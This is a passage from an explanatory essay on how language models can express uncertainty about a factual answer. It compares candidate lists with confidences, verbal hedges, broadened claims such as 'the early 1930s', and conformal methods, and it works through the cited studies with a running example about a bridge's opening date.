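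These experiments also don't overturn SelfReflect's negative findings. Puri and colleagues checked whether the listed answers were correct, but they didn't compare the lists with the answers the model gives when asked the same question many times separately. A list can include more correct answers and still misrepresent which answers the model treats as about equally likely.

### When the confidences add up to 100%

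On the medical task, the calibrated version's confidence in its first answer had a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.16 for the version trained without the Brier penalty. On the question-answering task, however, its error was 0.31, worse than the 0.13 for a model trained with the Brier penalty to give only one answer.

Puri and colleagues traced this to the model's tendency to make its three confidences add up to 100%. That total is right only if the correct answer is always on the list, and it was there less than 30% of the time. The total stated confidence was off by 44 points on average. They thought training might remove the tendency, but it didn't.

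The reward only weakly discourages the model from inflating its confidences so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the honest confidences are 15%, 7% and 5%, and the model writes 50%, 30% and 20% instead. This lowers its reward by about 0.07 points on average, while each correct answer adds a full point. In the bridge example the habit would do little harm, because the three leading years account for 92 of the 100 samples. For an obscure bridge it would hide the most important fact, that the date is probably some other year.

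### A fixed number of candidates

The instructions require exactly K answers, so when K is 3, a model that gives 1931 in 97 of 100 samples must still name two other years. Without confidences, its list looks the same as a list for a three-way tie. With confidences, it could write "1931, 97%; 1932, 2%; 1934, 1%". This is a clumsy way to show that it has only one serious candidate, and it works only if the figures are reliable.

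Letting the model choose K would not solve the problem under the same reward. The table shows its expected reward for the bridge if it gives honest confidences.

| List | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.18 |
| 1931, 1932 | 0.58 |
| 1931, 1932, 1934 | 0.73 |
| All four years | 0.84 |
| All four years and 1066 | 0.87 |

Adding even an impossible year to the list raises the reward, because the Brier penalty is averaged over the list and an entry with almost no penalty lowers that average. A developer who wants lists of varying length has to subtract from the reward for each extra candidate, as set utilities do.

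The alternative is to keep K fixed in training and shorten the list before the user sees it. Dropping candidates below 20% would reduce the three bridge candidates to "1931 or 1932", and the 97% case to "1931". The developer could set this cutoff by conformal prediction, since training on this reward doesn't guarantee any particular coverage. Shortening the list doesn't help when K is too small. If four years each had a 25% chance and the model could name only three, it would have to drop one arbitrarily. The only sign of the missing year would be that the three confidences added up to 75%, and the user wouldn't see even that if the model raised them to total 100%.

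## Hedging a single answer in words

The simplest way to soften a flat answer is to add "I think," as in "I think it opened in 1931." A reader then knows that the date may be wrong and is worth checking, but she doesn't know that the only close alternative is 1932.

"I think" also conveys more confidence than the model has. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several psychology studies into a table of how people interpret 115 such phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. In their table, "I think" corresponds to 63%. A reader who interprets it that way will be 21 percentage points too confident in 1931.

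### Scoring a hedge

The faithfulness score of Yona and colleagues compares how decisive a claim sounds with how consistently the model makes it. The unhedged "1931" gets 0.42. If "I think" sounds 63% sure, the hedged answer gets 1 − |0.63 − 0.42| = 0.79. For a reply with n claims, the score uses the average gap:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisivenessᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Averaging the gaps can hide an overconfident claim. Suppose every sample agrees that the bridge is made of steel. "It's a steel bridge that opened in 1931" has a gap of 0 for the material and 0.58 for the date, so it scores 0.71, even though the date is as overconfident as before. Adding "I think" before the date raises the score to about 0.9.

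Yona and colleagues considered only explicit hedges and excluded replies like "either x or y", which express doubt by offering alternatives. Naming the rival year therefore doesn't count as a hedge in their work.

They tested five models from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, on two sets of factual questions. To compare the models fairly, they averaged the score at each of ten levels of confidence and then averaged the ten results. A model that never hedges gets 0.5 on this measure, because the score for each answer equals the model's confidence in it.

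With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on one set of questions, but the other nine results were between 0.51 and 0.59. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline, which is too low. A model that called every answer fifty-fifty would score 0.75, because confidence is on average 0.25 away from the middle of the scale. No way of hedging that ignores confidence can score higher. So even the score of 0.70 doesn't show that the model's wording depended on its confidence.

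### Models after 2024

These results are for models from 2024. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, including the GPT-5 family, in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They checked whether the wording of an answer matched how likely it was to be right, so their results are about calibration, not faithfulness.

On a set of obscure factual questions, GPT-5 mini's wording had a calibration error of 48 points by default and 34 points when it was prompted to hedge. Its right answers sounded more confident than its wrong ones 76% of the time by default and 81% with the prompt. On questions from real web searches, those percentages fell to 54% and 60%, where chance is 50%. Prompting the model to hedge seems to help, but it leaves a large gap between how confident the answers sound and how often they are right.

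Tao and colleagues also collected 50,000 human ratings of hedged sentences to check how well programs judge the confidence a sentence conveys. GPT-5, using the prompt from Yona and colleagues, typically missed the human average by about 17 points out of 100. A small model trained on human ratings missed by about 7. Both figures probably understate the difficulty, because Tao and colleagues discarded roughly three-quarters of the ratings, mostly for being too far from the average. People disagree a good deal about what a hedge means, so no wording can match the model's confidence for every reader.

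### Training the hedge to fit the samples

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, October 2025) showed that fine-tuning works better than instructions.

1. Sample ten answers to each of 5,654 training questions.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. Convert that share into a phrase, using research on how people interpret such phrases. "Likely" stands for 55% to 70%, "possible" for 40% to 55% and "somewhat doubtful" for 30% to 40%.
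4. Add the phrase to the end of the answer, or have a second model work it into the sentence.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers.

The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. After training, the model can hedge in a single reply, without repeated sampling. The table shows faithfulness on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, averaged over confidence levels as before.

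| Version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, phrase at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, phrase in the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The larger OLMo model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, scoring 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points across the three sets.

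The trained model's wording follows its confidence, though imperfectly. It scored 0.78 using the whole range of phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", while a model that used the same mix at random would score only about 0.63. Calling everything fifty-fifty, however, would score 0.75, which is almost as high. The trained model's worst errors were often answers that it gave consistently but hedged too much.

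The method handles the bridge question badly. Training leaves the answer distribution roughly as it was, so in 42 of 100 conversations the reply would be "It is possible that the bridge opened in 1931." In 40 others it would be "It is somewhat doubtful that the bridge opened in 1932." The two years are nearly tied, but a boundary at 40% separates them, so one sounds plausible and the other doesn't. The first reply has a faithfulness of about 0.95 but doesn't mention 1932.

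The phrase for 10% or less is "impossible". Someone who asks when the bridge opened might therefore be told "It is impossible that the bridge opened in 1958," which is odd and also false by the model's own figures. On PopQA, the larger OLMo model used "impossible" in 34% of its replies, even with greedy decoding. At such low confidence, it would be better to say "I don't know" or to name the leading candidates.

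### What a model means by "very likely"

A model's hedges could still be useful if it used them consistently in its own way. If it always wrote "perhaps" at 80% confidence, for example, a developer could translate the word into that number. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, the study measures how consistent a model's samples are, on average, when it uses that phrase.

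Within one set of questions, this average predicted the model's confidence in new answers fairly well, with errors of 8 to 16 points. On a different set of questions, the errors grew to between 12 and 29 points, with GPT-5's rising from 11 to 26. A translation table that works for history questions might therefore fail on medical ones.

Different phrases also stood for nearly the same confidence. The confidence levels of GPT-5's phrases varied by about 16% of their mean, so if the mean were 70%, a typical phrase would be only 11 points away from it. Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn something from this model saying "I'm not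 sure", but little from whether it says "probably" or "possibly".

Duan and colleagues instead worked out what each phrase should mean from how often the answers containing it were right. The table compares the human interpretations with some of their results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on science questions.

| Phrase | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 68% | 92% |
| "I think" | 71% | 63% |
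| "Very likely" | 36% | 85% |
| "Likely" | 0% | 66% |

If these figures are accurate, a reader should trust GPT-4o more when it says "I think" than when it says "very likely". But the exact figures are doubtful, because it's hard to believe that GPT-4o was never right when it wrote "likely", and several unrelated phrases got identical values, which suggests there were few examples of each. The figures also measure how often the model was right, not how confident it was.

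The broader finding is more convincing. On school mathematics problems, ranking GPT-4o's answers by what its confidence phrases mean to people put right answers above wrong ones only 41% of the time, worse than chance. Using values fitted to the model instead raised this to about 60%.

Both studies suggest that developers shouldn't leave the choice of phrase to an untrained model. A program that already has the sample shares can choose the phrase by a fixed rule.

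### How readers respond

Even a well-chosen hedge is useful only if people act on it. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For two groups, a random half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was first-person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems"). Everyone could search the internet.

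| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |

First-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system, which gives a company a commercial reason to avoid them. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects on agreement and accuracy, and those effects were not statistically significant. People without AI did best, which isn't surprising given that the AI was no more accurate than chance.

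Hedging may not put people off in the same way when it matches the actual uncertainty. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to more trust and satisfaction than wording that was too confident or not confident enough.

The exact words matter too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a long list of phrases to see how often people relied on an answer introduced by each one. It found that 4% relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% on "I'm fairly sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so there may have been only about 25 readers per phrase, and the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance. The difference between either of those and "not sure, maybe" is much too large to be chance.

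In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. With the models' usual explanations, people gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only 59% to 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the models had useful information that their wording didn't convey.

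The researchers then had the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' estimates rose in that order. They also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model writes "I think it opened in 1931" and then adds a paragraph on the bridge's construction, the extra length may weaken the hedge.

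When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers didn't become more accurate, because most knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. This is a strong reason to name 1932, because a person who can't correct the date herself then at least has a second year to look for.

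Percentages are more precise than phrases, and they avoid the disagreement over what "likely" means. When Eikema and colleagues trained a version of their model to give a number instead of a phrase, its faithfulness on PopQA was 0.81, slightly better than the 0.78 with phrases. Evidence on whether numbers help readers is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite one experiment in which numerical confidence improved people's performance, but warn that people often misinterpret numbers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, in a 2026 paper, review another experiment in which people followed confidence scores sensibly but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

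### The objection to blanket hedging

One objection is that hedges are easy to add, and if every answer starts with "I think", readers can't tell which ones to check.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges made people more accurate even though they were placed at random. They seem to have worked mainly as a general warning about the system. People who saw first-person hedges were right on 73.6% of the questions where the AI did not hedge, compared with 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge. (The two figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough.) A general warning is useful when half the answers are wrong. If 95% were right, people who heeded it would mostly be checking correct answers, and one notice at the top of the page could have the same effect.

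Hedges have to vary with confidence. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how much this matters in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. Their 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place, and judged whether the AI had chosen the right one. One group could see the board, and the other four had to rely on the AI's messages. With the AI's usual messages and no view of the board, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and hedged the wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

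A real system couldn't match that result, because the researchers placed the hedges using their knowledge of which moves were wrong. In another version, the hedges depended on how widely the AI's stated beliefs were spread over the pieces. That measure was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors, and people who followed these hedges did not make better decisions.

Near-ties may be especially hard to hedge in words. In tests of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the models' stated uncertainty. If the same is true of similar dates, a model's stated uncertainty often won't reflect the tie between 1931 and 1932, and the developer will need to sample the model's answers to detect it.

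### Wording a tie

Readers also infer a reason for the doubt from the wording of a hedge. Kim and colleagues asked participants why they thought the AI had expressed uncertainty. Among those who saw impersonal hedges, 51.5% blamed conflicting information or a hard question, and 7.4% blamed the AI's own limitations. Among those who saw first-person hedges, the figures were 41.3% and 20.7%. "It's unclear when the bridge opened" may therefore lead a reader to think that historians don't know, even if the date is on record.

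The table shows how well some possible wordings fit the bridge samples.

| Wording | What it implies | Fit with the samples |
|---|---|---|
| "It was probably 1931" | 1931 is more likely than all other years combined | Poor: 1931 has 42% |
| "1931, or possibly 1932" | 1931 is well ahead | Poor: the gap is 2 points |
| "Either 1931 or 1932" | No other year is a candidate | Ignores 18 samples |
| "1931 and 1932 are about equally likely" | Neither year leads | Right, but vague about other years |
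| "Sources disagree on 1931 or 1932" | The model has compared sources | Unfounded unless it has |
| "Very likely 1931 or 1932, but I can't tell which" | The pair is about 85% likely, neither year leads, and the doubt is the model's | Close: the pair has 82% |

The last wording is the best. As a claim about the pair, it has a faithfulness of 0.97, and it gives a reader both years to check. A model that gives 1931 in 60 samples and 1932 in 35 should instead answer "probably 1931, but possibly 1932".

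## Giving a broader answer that covers the candidates

"It opened in the early 1930s" is true if the bridge opened in 1931, 1932 or 1934, and those years account for 92 of the model's 100 samples. The model can therefore leave out "I think" and still convey roughly the right confidence, though the reader no longer gets a specific year. This unhedged sentence scores 0.92 on Yona and colleagues' faithfulness measure, compared with 0.42 for an unhedged "1931".

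### How people choose a level of detail

People often make this trade. Someone who isn't sure how long a drive takes may answer "four to five hours" or "three to six hours". Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, found that people weighed accuracy against informativeness when they ranked such estimates. Their *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997) describes one of the questions. People saw two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the right number was 159. Only the wider range contains it, but 90% of people judged "140–150" the better estimate.

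In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster also asked 43 people to answer 42 questions with ranges they were 95% confident contained the answer. Only 43% of the ranges did, and the typical person's ranges would have had to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Another 44 people answered the same questions as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and their ranges were about as wide. Overconfidence probably explains part of this, but Yaniv and Foster suggest that people also avoid ranges so wide that they seem worthless, even when the instructions call for them.

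They recommend treating the width of a range as a sign of how far off it might be. In the casual group, 80% of the ranges had a midpoint within about one and a half widths of the truth, so a person who names a decade is rarely wrong by a century. A language model's errors may not follow this pattern. If the bridge opened in 1958, an answer of "the early 1930s" is off by about five times its own width, and a reader used to human estimates won't expect that.

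Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, studied the choice between a precise and a broad answer. They gave 40 students 40 questions with numerical answers, such as when Boris Becker last won the men's final at Wimbledon. The students answered each question twice, once with a narrow range (three years for Becker) and once with a wide one (ten years). They then imagined being expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which answer to give.

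The students chose the narrow answer 41% of the time. Overall, 32% of the narrow answers and 75% of the wide ones were right, and the answers the students chose were right 59% of the time. They chose fairly sensibly, since the narrow answer was right 50% of the time when they gave it and would have been right only 21% of the time when they gave the wide one.

In a second experiment, 32 students also rated their confidence. On average, they were 45% confident in their narrow answers, of which 28% were right, and 71% confident in their wide answers, of which 65% were right. So when the students gave wide answers, they were right more often and their confidence was closer to their accuracy.

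Most of these choices fit a simple rule of giving the most precise answer that is likely enough to be right. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008) reports that this rule correctly predicted about 90% of the choices, while a more complex rule that compared the expected value of both answers predicted 76%.

Ackerman and Goldsmith then showed where the simple rule fails. They let 24 students choose ranges of any width and asked them to be as helpful as possible to a friend. Half of the 40 questions were moderately hard and half were very hard. Under the rule, the students should have widened their ranges on the very hard questions until they were about as sure of those answers as of the others. They didn't widen them enough, and their answers were right 63% of the time on the moderately hard questions but 37% on the very hard ones. Their average confidence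 also fell, from 71% to 60%, so they were partly aware of the problem.

Ackerman and Goldsmith also estimated the lowest confidence at which each student was normally willing to answer, which averaged 69%. On the very hard questions, 45% of the answers fell below the student's own minimum, compared with 27% on the other questions. Lack of knowledge seems to cause this. In another experiment, students first read short texts that happened to contain the answers to half of the very hard questions. Only 25% of their answers to those questions fell below the minimum, compared with 45% for the rest.

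The proposed explanation is that people also have a minimum for informativeness. Someone with no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out could safely say "between 1880 and 1970", but that would sound ridiculous, so she gives a narrower answer that she doesn't really believe. She could also admit that she doesn't know. When students were allowed to reply "don't know", they did so on 45% of the very hard questions and 30% of the others. The share of answers below their own minimum for confidence fell from about 35% to 17%.

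A program can apply the simple rule more strictly than the students did. If the minimum is 80%, the most precise acceptable answer about the bridge is "1931 or 1932", which covers 82 samples. If the minimum is 90%, the answer becomes "the early 1930s". But a program that only checks the minimum will also give answers as vague as "between 1880 and 1970", so the developer has to set a separate limit on vagueness.

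### Conformal Linguistic Calibration

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, turn the idea into an automatic procedure. They treat "I don't know" as the broadest possible answer, since it rules nothing out, and look for a more useful answer between that and a specific one.

1. Sample 100 answers to the question.
2. Have a language model list the distinct answers, then count how many samples match each.
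3. Start a set with the most common answer and add the others one or a few at a time, beginning with those closest to it in meaning.
4. For each set, have a language model write a claim that fits every answer in the set and none of the answers outside it.
5. Use questions with known answers to choose a cutoff, the share of the samples that a claim must cover.

The third step differs from the usual conformal method, which adds the most frequent answers first. Suppose a model is asked when Brexit happened and mostly answers 2020 but sometimes 2016 or 2019. Jiang and colleagues would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 were more frequent, because "2019 or 2020" is easier to describe in a single phrase. They have a language model judge how close answers are because they found that standard similarity scores handle dates, places and numbers poorly.

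In the fourth step, they present the answers to the language model as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes. Without this framing, the model's claim often left out answers that the model recognized as false. A human check of 53 claims suggests the step works fairly well. The claims covered 91% of the answers they were meant to cover, and 81% of the answers they did cover were intended.

For the bridge, the procedure might produce these claims.

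| Cutoff | Years in the set | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 42% | 1931 | "It opened in 1931" |
| 43% to 82% | 1931, 1932 | "It opened in 1931 or 1932" |
| 83% to 92% | 1931, 1932, 1934 | "It opened in the early 1930s" |
| 93% to 100% | All four | "It opened between 1931 and 1958" |

The cutoff comes from a statistical test called Learn-Then-Test. The developer sets the highest tolerable error rate and then, for each cutoff, tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above that limit. Suppose the limit is 40%, and at a cutoff of 90% the claims are wrong on 170 of 500 calibration questions. If the true error rate were 40% or more, the chance of seeing 170 or fewer errors would be less than 1%, so this cutoff passes. The test has to be stricter when there are many cutoffs to try, because one could pass by luck. Choosing the lowest cutoff that passes keeps the answers as specific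 as the limit allows.

Simpler conformal methods assume that a higher cutoff never makes the answers less accurate. Jiang and colleagues use this test because that assumption may not hold when a language model writes the claims. As with conformal lists, the guarantee holds on average across questions.

### Results, and the alternative of asking for vagueness

Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure with Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, and had GPT-4o write the broader claims. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed to be hard for GPT-4, and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. They counted a claim as right, however broad, if it was relevant and consistent with the known answer.

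On both sets, accuracy rose as the claims became broader and stayed just above the guaranteed minimum. On SimpleQA, the small model eventually beat GPT-4o, which answered 38.2% of those questions correctly. But GPT-4o had to give exact answers, so the small model won by doing an easier task.

The guarantees on SimpleQA were also weak. In the first version of *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, the tolerated error rates ranged from 55% to 95%, so even the strictest target allowed more than half of the claims to be wrong. A developer who wants 90% accuracy from a model this weak would probably have to accept claims that contain almost no information.

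For example, when asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model most often answered Kyiv, which is wrong. The next claim, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", is also wrong. The claim became correct only after the procedure dropped "central or eastern", leaving "a major cultural and historical center in Ukraine". A reader would learn the country, but the rest of the phrase adds little.

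Broadening also beat a system that declined to answer whenever too few samples gave its most common answer, and the gap was especially large on SimpleQA. This comparison favors broadening, because a vague true claim counted as much as an exact one. Jiang and colleagues did measure the loss of specificity, using a score for how hard a claim would be to predict in advance. The score fell steadily as the claims covered more samples.

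Asking the model to be less specific when it is unsure would take much less computation. In the first version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues tried this with the same Llama model, telling it how confident it should be in the rewritten claim. The model could write vaguer sentences, and tended to do so by replacing names with "someone" or "something", but it couldn't match the vagueness to its own uncertainty. It dropped details it could have kept when modest confidence was enough, and it often didn't broaden the claim enough when the target was high.

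The full procedure needs 100 samples and many more calls to a language model for each question. To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to rewrite a claim to a requested level of confidence in one step, using 3,770 examples from the full procedure. In biographies, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose with the confidence they requested. Without this training, the model didn't follow such requests consistently.

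### Deleting doubtful claims or broadening them

Removing the claims most likely to be wrong can also make a text more accurate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split a reply into separate claims and drop the doubtful ones, using a conformal guarantee to decide how many to drop. This doesn't help when someone asks only when a bridge opened, because deleting the date leaves no answer. In a longer reply, it can remove more information than necessary. Deleting the date from "It's a steel bridge that opened in 1931" leaves "It's a steel bridge", although the model could have said "It's a steel bridge from the early 1930s".

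*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) compares the two approaches. It uses the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which at its launch in 2023 credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had taken such pictures nearly two decades earlier. Removing "very first" would have made the claim true while still telling the reader something about the telescope.

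In their method, a model writes a reply, splits it into short claims and gives each one a confidence score. For each claim that scores below a chosen threshold, it writes and scores a series of vaguer versions. It keeps the most specific version that passes, or drops the claim if none does, which is the same rule that Goldsmith and colleagues' students mostly followed. It then joins the remaining claims into a new text.

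To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues estimate how far each claim narrows down the possibilities:

information = 1 − log(number of things the claim fits) / log(number of things of that type)

For instance, the public database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, "born in England" scores 0.28, and omitting the birthplace scores 0. Broadening the birthplace to "England" thus keeps about 70% of the information.

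They tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions about other subjects. Their main measure combines the error rates at different amounts of retained information. Compared with deletion, broadening lowered this measure by an average of 21% on the biographies and 13% on the other questions. They also told the models to match their level of detail to their uncertainty while writing. At the same amount of retained information, those replies had error rates 12 and 10 percentage points higher than replies broadened afterwards. Jiang and colleagues' finding about simple prompts therefore seems to hold for newer models too.

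The method uses the model's stated confidence, which can be far too high. If the stated confidence in a false date is high, the date passes the threshold and stays in the text. Goren and colleagues found that stated confidence worked better than two alternatives based on the model's probabilities, but they acknowledge that no choice of score removes this problem.

A more accurate reply isn't always more useful. Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 pairs of replies, each with an original and a broadened version, without knowing which was which. It preferred the broadened reply in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. For replies by GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, it preferred the broadened version in only 3 of 20 pairs and the original in 12. Often both versions were about equally correct, and the original contained more detail. A human judge agreed with GPT-5.6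 Sol on 25 of 30 pairs.

Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the result makes sense because a model that makes few errors has less to gain from broadening and more correct detail to lose. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger than GPT-5.2, so broadening every claim below a threshold probably makes their replies worse on most ordinary questions. Broadening only the few claims on which the model's samples really differ seems more promising.

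### Claims that are true but empty

Broader claims are harder to get wrong, so a method that aims only for accuracy can produce claims that contain almost no information. In the first version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues give an example in which their trained model rewrites "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994". When asked for a moderately confident version, it sensibly shortens the date to 1994. When asked for a more confident one, it writes that he was born on a day "that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is probably true but would be just as true of almost anyone else.

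Goren and colleagues give similar examples. One question comes from someone whose friend hasn't replied for three days after a small argument. The original answer suggests that the friend may be upset, unsure how to respond, overwhelmed or busy. At a threshold of 90%, this becomes "Your friend might be experiencing something or be in a particular state." The method replaced the four explanations, which were the useful part of the answer, with a description that fits everybody.

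Making an answer vaguer doesn't guarantee that it's accurate. In a reply about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign in which people poured ice water over themselves, 55% of the original claims failed a check against Wikipedia. The vaguer version produced at the strictest threshold shown had lost half its information and contained statements such as "Beyoncé joined an online activity", but 26% of its claims still failed.

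Ackerman and Goldsmith's second minimum is a good remedy. If the most specific claim that passes the confidence test is too vague to be useful, the model should say it doesn't know. The limit has to depend on the question and the reader, because a fixed limit in years would suit some of them badly. To prepare their experiments, Ackerman and Goldsmith asked three Israeli students which answers were too coarse to give. The students accepted "1920–1950" for Franklin Roosevelt's first election as US president but rejected "1900–1930" for David Ben-Gurion's arrival in what is now Israel. Both ranges span 30 years, but every Israeli high school student learns about Ben-Gurion's arrival.

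### When a list is more honest

Some candidates have no useful description in common. If half of a model's samples are 1931 and half are 1958, "between 1931 and 1958" covers both but also includes 26 years the model never gave. A reader might reasonably settle on the mid-1940s, which the samples don't support. "1931 or 1958" is shorter and much more informative. The same problem arises with categories. If a doctor can't tell whether a patient has appendicitis or a kidney stone, "an abdominal problem" covers both but adds nothing to what the patient already knew.

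In the running example, "the early 1930s" sounds natural because the three leading years are close together, but it leaves out that only two years are serious candidates. Like Grice's traveler, someone who reads it will wrongly conclude that the model can't be more exact.

The size of the loss depends on how the reader interprets the phrase. Suppose she takes "the early 1930s" to mean 1930 to 1934, with each year equally likely. She then gives 1931 and 1932 a combined 40%, although they make up 82% of the samples, and gives another 40% to 1930 and 1933, neither of which appears in the samples. Half of her probability would have to move to match the model's answer distribution. After an unhedged "1931", 58% would have to move, so the broad answer is only slightly better on this measure. After "1931 or 1932", with each year equally likely, only 18% would have to move.

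A broad answer can be accurate and still describe the candidates poorly. A list is more honest when a few candidates have most of the probability, especially if the values between them are not candidates.

A broad answer describes the model's state better when the samples are spread over many neighboring values. If each year from 1930 to 1934 had 20 samples, "the early 1930s" would convey this as well as a list of the five years, in fewer words.

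A broad answer can also be correct when none of the sampled answers is. If the bridge opened in 1933, "1931 or 1932" is wrong, and so is a list of all four years the model gave, but "the early 1930s" is right. Azizi found that small models often never sample the correct answer. A range helps in such cases only if the model's errors tend to be close to the truth, which is more plausible for dates and quantities than for names.

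An answer can also combine the two forms, as in "the early 1930s, most likely 1931 or 1932". This takes a few more words, but it names the serious candidates and still allows for 1933 and 1934.

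## Choosing between one answer, a list, a broader answer and no answer

The model's samples determine which replies it can honestly give, and the best of those depends on what the person will do with the reply and how serious a mistake would be. A historian about to search an archive and a mason about to engrave a plaque may ask the same question about the bridge but need different replies. A developer can build this choice into a system as a series of steps.

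1. Find out why the samples differ. If several answers are correct, as with a request for any firm that worked on the bridge, give one without a hedge. If the question has several readings, consider asking which one the user means.
2. Look the answer up if that is quick. A search that finds the opening date removes the tie.
3. Consider what the user will do with the reply. If every serious candidate leads to the same action, the choice between them doesn't matter.
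4. Compare the leading answer's chance of being right with the chance the user needs. If it is high enough, give that answer alone.
5. If it isn't, name the candidates when two or three of them have most of the probability. Give a broader answer when the probability is spread over many neighboring values.
6. Say "I don't know" if neither a list nor a broader answer would narrow things down usefully.

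A longer reply can also leave out uncertain details that aren't essential, as OpenAI recommends. A paragraph about the bridge's steelwork, for example, doesn't need the opening date.

### Searching an archive

Suppose the historian wants the newspaper report of the opening, and the archive has one bound volume for each year. She opens volumes until she finds the report. If the sample shares are the true odds and she follows them in order, the average number of volumes she opens is

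0.42 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.08 × 4 = 1.84

The table compares this with other replies, given some plausible ways of searching.

| Reply | How she searches | Volumes opened on average |
|---|---|---|
| "1931, then 1932, 1934 and 1958" | In that order | 1.84 |
| The same four years, unordered | At random among the four | 2.50 |
| "The early 1930s" | From 1930 onward | 4.86 |
| "1931" | Outward from 1931, later years first | 6.14 |
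| "I don't know" | At random through the century | 50.50 |

The order of the two leading years hardly matters, since starting with 1932 would raise the average only to 1.86. Including 1958 matters much more. That year has only an 8% chance, but it accounts for about 4.3 of the 6.14 volumes she opens on average after an answer of just "1931", because she reaches it last. A long list does her little harm because she can stop as soon as she finds the report.

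### Engraving a plaque

The mason can't try one year and then another. Suppose that engraving the wrong year costs ten times as much as a delay in which he finds the right date. If a year has probability p of being right, engraving it now has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − p), compared with 1 for the delay. Engraving now is cheaper only if p is above 90%. In general, he should go ahead only if

p > 1 − (cost of a delay / cost of an error)

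The expected loss for 1931 is 5.8, so the model shouldn't give it as the final answer. Since 1931 has a 42% chance of being right, engraving it would make sense only if an error were less than about 1.7 times as bad as a delay. The best reply is something like "I'd wait to engrave a year. It was very likely 1931 or 1932, but I can't tell which, and a newspaper from the time should settle it."

A plaque could also read "Opened in the early 1930s". 92% of the samples agree with this wording, so its expected loss is 0.8, which is 0.2 less than the loss from delay. But if the people paying for the plaque value the missing precision at more than 0.2, they should wait.

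The 90% has to be a measured chance of being right, not just a share of the samples, because a model can make the same error in many of them.

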